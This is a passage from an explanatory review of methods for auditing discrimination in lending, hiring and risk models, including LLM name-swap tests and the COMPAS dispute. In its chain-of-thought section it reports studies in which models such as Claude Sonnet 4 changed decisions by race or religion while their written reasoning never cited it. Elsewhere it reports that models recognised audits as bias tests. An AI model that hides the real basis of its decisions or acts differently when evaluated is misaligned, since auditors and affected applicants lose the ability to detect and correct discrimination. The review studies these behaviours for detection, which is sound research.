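An auditor also has to combine local explanations, which each explain a single prediction, into a finding about a group. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) critically examines this use. The results can depend on how the auditor combines the explanations and on which method produced them.

In the lending study, the three best-performing tools shared 7.7 of their ten inputs on average for the small models and 5.7 for the large ones. The weakest tools shared fewer than one. The tools based on the same method, SHAP, shared 5.5 inputs for the small models but only 2.1 for the large ones, because the companies combined SHAP values with information about race in different ways.

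Some of this disagreement is harmless. If one tool picks payments that were 30 days late and another picks payments that were 60 days late, a lender learns much the same from both. When Blattner and colleagues grouped inputs by the kind of information they contained, agreement among the SHAP tools for the large models rose from 2.1 to 3.6. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 7.2, but there were only four types, so tools could agree even if the inputs they picked had little else in common.

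The remaining disagreement could matter in a disparate-impact case. A lender may find it easier to justify counting late payments than counting the number of accounts a person holds. If two reasonable tools identify different inputs as responsible, each side's expert can choose the tool that favors that side.

The companies also suggested changes that might get refused applicants approved within a year, and this advice varied even more. Two companies' suggestions shared no inputs for 62% of applicants with the logistic regression and 88% with XGBoost. In a shorter paper on the same study, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) relate their findings to what Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem, which is that explanation methods tend to give conflicting accounts of the same model.

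When explanations disagree, at least one is incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, researchers can test explanation methods on artificial data for which they know the correct explanations. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods this way and found that correlation between inputs affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. This is a problem for discrimination audits, where the inputs of most interest are often proxies that correlate with one another. LIME in particular got worse as the number of inputs grew. Alkhonini and Fkih also recommend repeating each test with several random starting points, because a single run can be misleading.

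### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still work badly for the group an auditor is most concerned about. Suppose a simple formula used to explain a complex model gives the same decision as the model for 95% of 2,000 applicants, split equally between groups A and B. The formula could match the model for 98% of A and 92% of B, which would make it wrong about 20 people in A and 80 in B. An auditor who relied on it would know less about how the model treats B.

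In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences using four explanation methods, four common data sets and two types of black-box model. They found significant gaps between groups for both main families of explanation method. Training the explanation method to be more robust narrowed the gaps in some cases. In a simulation, more equal explanations substantially improved the accuracy of decisions about underserved groups, though real decision-makers might not use explanations as the simulated ones did. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) study the same problem and stress that research with human subjects is a critical complement to such measurements.

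*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviewed more than 300 publications and found no measure of whether all groups can equally understand an explanation and act on it. For example, two applicants refused credit might receive equally accurate explanations, but only one might know what "revolving credit utilisation" means.

### Which claims have support?

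Researchers often claim more than these tests support. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) collected 175 articles that claim explanations help with fairness and sorted the claims into seven types. Their initial search covered articles available by September 2022, so it predates the text classifier studies described above.

| Claim about explanations | Deck and colleagues' assessment |
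|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Too vague, because people can understand an unfair model and can measure outcomes without explanations |
| They let people report on fairness | They can show use of a protected attribute, but low importance doesn't imply equal outcomes |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | Possible, but the answer depends on assumptions about which differences are unfair |
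| They let people reduce unfairness | Some methods aim to do this, but removing group information can make matters worse |
| They inform people's judgements of fairness | Some kinds can help, depending on the setting, but others mislead |
| They make people see a system as fairer | Tentative evidence, but a better impression may be undeserved |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Little evidence of practical benefit |

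The best-supported use of explanations is therefore fairly narrow. They can help an auditor see that a model uses a protected attribute, or suggest inputs to investigate. They are much weaker evidence that a model does not discriminate, as the example of the blind lender showed.

Deck and colleagues' warning about removing group information also applies to the hate speech models. The language of hate speech varies with its target, so a model that learns different patterns for different groups may protect all of them better. A penalty on group words could erase those patterns, and the patterns that remain might mostly fit the largest group. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this does not have to happen, but a developer would have to measure each group's error rates to find out whether it had.

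An owner can also make a model's explanations look fair while its decisions stay biased. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations of a finished model can't establish that the model's reasoning is fair, and that an auditor would need causal assumptions to do so. An auditor should therefore investigate when an explanation is worrying, but should not clear a model because its explanations look harmless.

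### Do people notice unfair decisions?

Explanations are often meant for someone who has to judge a decision, such as a loan officer or the applicant. Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed each of more than 160 online workers one of four kinds of explanation and asked how fair a model's decisions were. Some kinds were better at revealing a problem with the whole model, and others at revealing unequal treatment in a particular case. Deck and colleagues take this and similar work as evidence that some explanations help people recognise unfairness, but that the setting matters a great deal.

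Other experiments they review show that people easily misjudge fairness. In one, people judged mainly by whether the decision was favourable, and tended to call unfavourable decisions unfair whatever the explanation. In another, explanations could make a system seem fairer and more trustworthy even when the scenario presented it as unfair. A company that tests its explanations by asking customers whether they feel fairly treated may therefore choose the most reassuring ones.

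People may do better when someone has already turned the explanations into a warning. Wang and colleagues also ran a human study and found that signals based on explanations can help people audit hate speech models. Using these signals is a more limited task than deciding what highlighted words imply about fairness.

Deck's co-author Jakob Schoeffer and other colleagues studied what people do with explanations as well as what they think. Participants read short biographies and decided each person's occupation with help from a model, which highlighted words to explain its recommendations. They overruled more of the recommendations that followed gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were clearly about gender, and were more likely to accept mistakes that followed those stereotypes when the words looked relevant to the job.

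The explanations did not help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case. Participants reacted to whether the highlighted words looked acceptable, but a model can make a stereotyped mistake using acceptable-looking words. For example, if most of the surgeons in its training data are men, it may learn to give extra weight to the medical terms that male surgeons tend to use about themselves, and a reader who sees those terms highlighted has little reason to object.

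## How is discrimination measured in language models?

An employer can give a language model such as GPT or Claude a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Pymetrics fits a model to each client's staff, but an employer using a language model this way needs no past decisions, so an auditor has no short formula to read and no training records from the employer to examine. A résumé is also free text with no fixed list of inputs, and it can reveal someone's sex or race through a name, pronoun, college or club. Explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME can score individual words, but most auditors change the text and see whether the decision changes.

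### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same résumé or loan file twice, changing only the name or the stated group, and compares the two decisions. Audit studies of employers use the same method.

A résumé audit of a language model is a true experiment because the auditor chooses the name. Both versions of the résumé contain the same experience and education, so the name can't be associated with either, and there are no confounders to adjust for. The design also works better on a model than on a recruiter, who would notice the same résumé arriving twice. A model can assess each version in a separate session with no record of the other. It can still answer the same request differently on different occasions, which adds some noise.

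In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. For each application, the model output yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, output yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in yes rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

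To check whether this could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with matching decisions. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that went each way, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

### What a name carries besides race

Strictly, the test measures the effect of a name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that names also convey education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a name might be responding to any of these. Titles have the same problem, since "Mrs." indicates marital status as well as sex.

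A model may also fail to associate the name with the intended group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, checked this by asking each model to state the applicant's race and gender, and the match rates were mostly above 90%. When Keita and colleagues combined names with other cues, four models recognised the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Without such a check, an auditor doesn't know whether a model that treats two names alike is ignoring race or has not detected it.

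Passing a name-swap test offers limited reassurance. Gaebler and colleagues used the applications of 801 candidates for teaching jobs in Texas. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the gaps in selection rates hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender fairly accurately from what was left. A screening tool that deletes names before scoring will pass every name-swap test, just as the hypothetical blind lender shows no effect of group membership despite its 22-point gap in approvals.

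### Which groups do the models favour?

The direction of the gap varies between models. These are some of the results from Gao and colleagues, where a positive number means that White names did better:

| Model | Released | Gap in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
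| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to shape their models' behaviour first overcorrected the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutral. They didn't test this explanation, and their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model.

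Even studies of that same model have found different biases. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, then compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. So GPT-3.5 favoured women when it gave scores and men when it gave yes-or-no answers, although the two studies also used different résumés.

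A gap in favour of Black or female applicants also points to disparate treatment, because the résumés are otherwise identical.

A smaller study of five recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), made 36 comparisons between groups and found no significant differences after correction for multiple testing. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, received 40,726 requests for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 points. However, the study used only twelve basic profiles for each field, and its ranking tests could have missed modest gaps in lending and medicine.

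### How prompts and context change the result

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a test with a short prompt and fail with a more realistic one. When simple prompts told the model not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 points or less. They then kept that instruction and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points.

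Phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have explained the direction of the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted them.

The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The stricter threshold may partly explain its return. In the lender example, the same 10-point penalty changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.50 but many at 0.85. A small preference in a language model could likewise affect no decisions until applicants are close to the cutoff.

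The two studies used different generations of models, so newer models may be more robust. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result doesn't establish this, because they didn't add the kind of context that brought the bias back in the older models.

#### What the auditor asks for

The measured bias also depends on what the model is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave men a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%, whereas most yes-or-no tests of models since 2024 show a preference for women.

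Part of this gap comes from the descriptions rather than the names. The researchers described the women with words such as "understanding" and the men with words such as "technical", to imitate how people often write about women and men. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of eight tests, and accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap in those four.

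Some screening systems use an embedding model instead of asking a model for a judgement. The embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, and the system ranks résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested three such models with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. The models favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages are shares of tests and don't show how large the gaps were. The researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the names of Black men, to reflect the US population, so the frequency of the names may partly explain the result.

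#### When the test itself causes the difference

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the form of an audit affects how models respond. When they showed a model one résumé under four different names, it ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of résumés that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. The researchers had to mix résumés of different quality and rotate the names among them to get a usable ranking.

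In these disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This is about twice the largest difference between racial groups, but the comparison is too imprecise to be sure which effect is larger. The researchers also nearly reported a false result when they tested alternative wording. By chance, Black applicants had been paired with weaker applications, which made them seem to do 0.32 points worse. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

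Choosing a baseline is another problem. If a Black-named applicant scores higher than a White-named one, the model might be rewarding the first name or penalising the second. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with a nameless version. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none, while a Claude model gave two qualified applicants higher scores with any of these names than with none.

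### PopResume and the routes a name swap leaves out

A name swap holds qualifications fixed, so it can't show how groups' outcomes compare when their qualifications differ. Suppose a screener gives applicants 2 points for each year of experience and adds 6 points for a woman's name. If the men who apply average eight years of experience and the women average five, both groups average 16 points. An auditor who swaps names will find a 6-point preference for women, while one who compares average scores will find no gap. Both results are correct, and both are needed to understand the screener.

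*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a data set of 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, designed to separate such effects. The researchers drew sex, race, age, state and education from a US population survey, and estimated years of experience from a survey that follows households over time. Education and experience therefore differ between groups roughly as they do among real workers. They picked first names to match each person's sex and age, and surnames to match their race.

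They use path-specific effects, which measure an attribute's influence along chosen routes in a causal graph, to divide the total effect of sex or race on a model's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and experience, which an employer might defend as a business necessity. The proxies are name and address. Because the effect of one group can depend on the other, the researchers calculate each effect in both orders and average the results, much as SHAP does.

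In the invented screener, moving from women to men raises the score by 6 points through qualifications and lowers it by 6 points through proxies, so the total change is zero.

Yu and colleagues had four text models and four models that also read images score the résumés from 0 to 100. Across occupations, formats and protected attributes, this gave 120 cases. Both qualifications and proxies had significant effects in 53 of them. Only qualifications did in six cases, and only proxies did in another six. In a further six, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so an auditor who measured only the total effect would have missed both. Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

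One of the paper's main findings is doubtful. In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, the researchers report a direct effect of sex or race, although the résumés stated neither. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names. But when a model infers sex or race from a name, the effect passes through the name and belongs in the proxy effect. The program writes each résumé using only the recorded facts, so sex and race should have no direct effect.

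The likely cause is measurement error. Before estimating the effects, the researchers merged variables with many possible values into broader categories. If they merged first names this way, some of the names' influence would be unaccounted for and would look like a direct effect, just as errors in the auditor's copy of the job records made the blind lender appear to penalise group B. Keeping every name separate would cause a different problem, because the method needs both sexes in each category and hardly any men are called Emily. Testing the method on a model with a known bias would show how large this error is, but Yu and colleagues have not yet done so.

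The approach is still useful for asking which differences an employer would have to justify. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to model-written text, such as invented applicant profiles, so that a user can remove some effects and keep others.

### Does a model's reasoning reveal bias?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model wrote that it was rejecting an applicant because of her sex, an auditor would hardly need statistics to show discrimination. A chain of thought that doesn't mention her sex is much weaker evidence that the model didn't discriminate.

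According to *The First Impression Problem* (2025), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often produce an explanation for an answer selected in advance. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a reading of 1,040 examples of biased reasoning, almost none of which mentioned the bias. These were older models, and many of the biases, such as a tendency to agree with an answer suggested in the prompt, were unrelated to protected attributes.

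Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model gave neutral-sounding justifications for both decisions and never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared five models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely correlated with bias in the answers (below 0.6 in most cases).

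#### Searching for biases that models don't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this silence into something an auditor can measure. Their program combines paired tests with a check of the reasoning:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style.
2. A language model edits each application to create one version that emphasises the feature and another that removes it. The program drops features whose edits change too much else.
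3. The model under audit decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test checks whether more decisions changed in one direction than in the other, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of features tested.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. The program reports a hidden bias if no more than 30% of these responses cite the feature as a reason.

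The researchers applied this to seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, calling the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in the first and acceptable in the second. Across all 2,500 loan applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

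Most effects were between 2 and 6 points. All the hidden gender biases favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. The program also found features a person might not have thought to test. Three models approved more loans when the application suggested good English, and two preferred formal writing. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. English proficiency could be a proxy for national origin, so a lender would want to know about that result even if it had never asked about origin.

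As a check, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases, some secretly and some openly. The program detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

The program counts a feature as mentioned even when the model's response calls it irrelevant, so it can exclude a bias that still affects decisions. It found few hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because the model's responses often mentioned applicants' demographics. In loan decisions, they described these as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An auditor looking for disparate treatment should keep the results that the program filters out, because the change in decisions matters whether or not the response mentions race.

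The edits are another weakness because they can change more than the intended feature. The program discarded 42% of the proposed features for this reason, and some faulty edits probably remained. The program also can't find a bias that the first language model doesn't suggest.

### Measuring race and gender inside the network

An auditor with access to a model's weights can check whether its internal calculations represent race or gender. Each layer of a language model represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. The auditor can test whether a pattern in these numbers encodes a protected attribute, and whether changing that pattern alters the model's decisions.

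Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for the other. They ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gives a direction u of length 1. They then edited the activations at every layer while the model assessed real résumés:

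new activations = old activations − (position along u − midpoint) × u

The midpoint is halfway between the two groups' average positions. If texts about White people average 4 along u and texts about Black people average 2, the edit moves every text to 3. The model can then no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups, and its other activations stay the same. The researchers made the same edit for gender.

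In four open models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Because the researchers had found the direction without using colleges, this result is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and then using it in their decisions. A paired test alone couldn't have distinguished this from a preference for one college's reputation.

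The edit did little damage to most of the models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of them, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

#### Features in clinical notes

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, a person can name what each feature represents. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used one to study two small Gemma-2 models with hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned the patient's race.

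They looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. In both models, it responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. To find out whether the feature affected decisions, they increased it artificially and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Increasing features for White patients had little effect. Race did not appear as a reason in any of the models' explanations.

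These figures show that the models associate Black patients with violence, but they don't measure how much race affects ordinary decisions. The researchers increased the feature's activation by an amount they chose for its effect on the answers, and a real note might never activate it so strongly.

Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine problems, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. On real notes and more detailed medical scenarios, the researchers removed every race-related feature they had identified, but the models' preference for "yes" or "no" changed by less than 3%, and stating that a patient was Black instead of White still shifted the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced this shift in four of five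 tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, a model may spread information about race over many features and mix it with medical concepts. If so, an auditor who removes the features labelled "race" and sees no change can't conclude that race has no influence. The labels can also be misleading. One feature with a published label about vehicle repairs responded to heart-valve replacements in the hospital notes.

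Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they edited a direction at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace mostly removed features at one layer and saw no improvement when they used five layers. The tasks and models also differed, so the two studies don't settle which technique is better. An outside auditor can't use either technique on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased, but they could edit only the open models.

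## What do the three approaches say about COMPAS?

COMPAS is a US tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. Most research on COMPAS uses one set of records that journalists collected in Broward County, Florida, and published in 2016.

Studies of these records often mix up three things: the score COMPAS gave a defendant, whether the defendant later reoffended, and the predictions of new models researchers trained on the same data. A finding about one may not hold for the others.

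### The Broward County records

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists built their dataset. The county sheriff gave them scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They then searched for each person's name and date of birth in criminal records up to April 1, 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. "Reoffending" means a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

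Researchers mostly use a smaller file of 7,214 people whom ProPublica meant to follow for at least two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in it. Two years had not yet passed for people scored after April 1, 2014, but ProPublica kept the 998 of them who had reoffended and dropped the rest. Without these 998, the reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Northpointe used the same data in its reply to ProPublica and didn't notice the mistake either.

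Other faults are harder to correct. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It’s COMPASlicated*, criticise researchers for using such data to demonstrate new methods without accounting for how criminal justice works. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their specific concerns about COMPAS, which include errors in recorded race, racial bias in the other variables and the lack of a reliable record of who actually reoffended. Unequal policing would both lengthen Black defendants' criminal records and raise their recorded reoffending, so a score based on those records would look accurate.

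*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the file also doesn't clearly indicate who stayed in jail before trial. This creates a selective labels problem, because a high score may have led a judge to detain someone who would otherwise have been free to reoffend.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more (medium or high) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. By that standard, COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. The table shows the error rates in ProPublica's file before and after Barenstein's correction.

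| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants. The ratio rose to three when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more as flags.

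Northpointe replied that the scores predicted about equally well for both races. It cited similar overall accuracy and the share of flagged people who did not reoffend. In the original file, that share was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants.

Both sides' figures come from the same counts, and Chouldechova's identity explains why they can differ. In the corrected data, the difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.73 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio is 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flags a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The higher predictive value for Black defendants offsets only part of this effect.

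Barenstein's correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. The false positive rate can't change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders.

The correction does more to weaken Northpointe's claim of equal prediction. The difference in predictive value grows from 4 points to 6, and its z-score rises from about 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance, to 2.7. A flag therefore indicates a somewhat higher recorded risk for a Black defendant than for a White one. By this measure, COMPAS is more lenient towards Black defendants than White ones, the opposite of ProPublica's accusation. But if the arrest records are biased, the true difference could be smaller or reversed.

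ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who reads the same score the same way for both sexes will overestimate women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Simple models that predict as well

There is good evidence that an interpretable model could replace COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid trained a model on the Broward records using only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues developed the CORELS algorithm, which produced the three-rule list described earlier, and found that such a list was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

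Northpointe, by then called equivant, objected to Dressel and Farid's study in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It complained that they had not tested their model on an independent sample. It also said they were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of those items assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score.

This reply, if correct, also weakens one argument against COMPAS. Rudin's estimate that 73% of long forms would contain a clerical mistake assumes 130 entries. If only ten of them affected the score, and clerks got 1% of entries wrong, about 10% of scores would be based on at least one mistake. But without the formula, outsiders can't check how many entries affect the score.

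Matching COMPAS's accuracy is not much of an achievement, though. In the corrected data, COMPAS is right 65.8% of the time, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 63.8% of the time. COMPAS is more useful for ranking people by risk. ProPublica found that it ranked a pair of defendants correctly about 66% of the time. Northpointe's own study reported 68% and described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

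These simple models show that a court could use a formula that defendants can read, but not that COMPAS uses the same formula or that the simple models are fair. A model that uses only age and past convictions will still flag Black defendants more often if they are younger on average or have longer records.

### Does COMPAS penalise Black defendants directly?

The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, but scores could still differ between Black and White defendants with similar records because COMPAS uses other inputs.

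ProPublica tested this with a regression that controlled for sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score.

This figure applies only to one type of defendant: a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who does not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score, calculated from ProPublica's coefficients, is 18% if he is White and 26% if he is Black. For a man under 25 with three prior offences who does reoffend, the chances are 78% and 85%, a relative increase of only 9%.

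#### The age curve

Rudin, Wang and Coker dispute this result in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They used public data to infer parts of the formula and concluded that the score doesn't fall in a straight line with age, contrary to Northpointe's description. After they subtracted their estimate of the age curve from the score, the remainder no longer necessarily depended on race.

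ProPublica's regression put people into just three age bands, so it could have attributed an effect of age to race. Suppose a score ignores race, and each extra year of age between 25 and 45 lowers the chance of a flag by 1 percentage point. If Black defendants in this age range are four years younger on average, a regression that treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike will show a 4-point penalty for being Black.

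Rudin, Wang and Coker showed that the data are compatible with a score that doesn't depend on race, but they didn't show that COMPAS is such a score. They also object to the secrecy of COMPAS. Their analysis suggests that its scores may often be miscomputed, and a defendant who can't see the calculation has little chance of finding the error.

#### A direct effect on the score but not on reoffending

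In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim compared race's effects on the COMPAS score with its effects on recorded reoffending. They contrasted White defendants with all other defendants. Their causal graph treats age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators.

| Effect of race | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct | Significant for the score, but not distinguishable from zero for reoffending |
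| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | Smaller for the score than for reoffending |
| Spurious, through age and sex | No significant difference between the two |

This is stronger evidence against COMPAS than the difference in error rates, because it suggests that the score adds a racial difference that isn't present in reoffending. A small minority of defendants account for most of the direct effect. Turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions also contributed to all three effects.

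However, "direct" here only means that the effect doesn't pass through any variable in the graph. According to ProPublica's main article, COMPAS also uses factors such as education and employment. If unemployment raises the score and is more common among non-White defendants, its effect will look like a direct effect of race, just as unrecorded debt could in the lender example. A judge may object to penalising unemployment, but that is different from penalising race itself.

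The direct effect of zero that Rho and colleagues reported doesn't contradict this result, because their graph had ruled one out.

#### What explanation methods can add

Outsiders can't submit invented defendants to COMPAS, so SHAP and LIME can at best explain a copy of it. We can't tell from Tan and colleagues' distilled copy how the score treats race, because the data probably lacked important inputs. Chang and colleagues' additive models gave conflicting results about race, and they predict reoffending instead of the score.

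*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) used a method that needs only recorded inputs and scores. The method measures how much the distribution of scores changes when one input is known. Age and number of prior offences affected the scores, but sex and race hardly did. But when the researchers applied the same method to the score's errors, race was influential.

This fits the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, since a score can depend little on race and still produce different errors for each group. But a small influence on the score is weak evidence of fairness. In ProPublica's file, race accounts for less than 6% of the variance in which Black and White defendants COMPAS flagged, even though the two groups' flag rates differ by 24 percentage points. The researchers also calculated a version of the measure that removes what each input shares with the others. It was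 zero for every input, including age, so we can learn very little from a zero for race.

### How much of the gap is spurious?

Causal studies of COMPAS have produced very different figures for the spurious effect of race. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, estimated it for reoffending at −2.6 percentage points, give or take 0.4. They compared the reoffending rate of White defendants with the rate if every defendant's race were set to White:

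spurious effect = Σ P(reoffends | White, z) × [P(z | White) − P(z)]

Here z is a combination of age and sex. The formula keeps the reoffending rate of White defendants in each combination and changes only how common the combinations are. White defendants therefore reoffend 2.6 points less often than they would if they had the same mix of ages and sexes as all defendants. Age accounts for 2.2 of these points and sex for 0.4. (The paper describes the defendants as people released on parole, but the records cover people awaiting trial.)

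Rho and colleagues studied the COMPAS score instead, and compared Black defendants with everyone else. They estimated that the spurious effect of race raises the chance of a score above 5 by 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points. This is about ten times as large as the effect on reoffending, but the two estimates measure different things.

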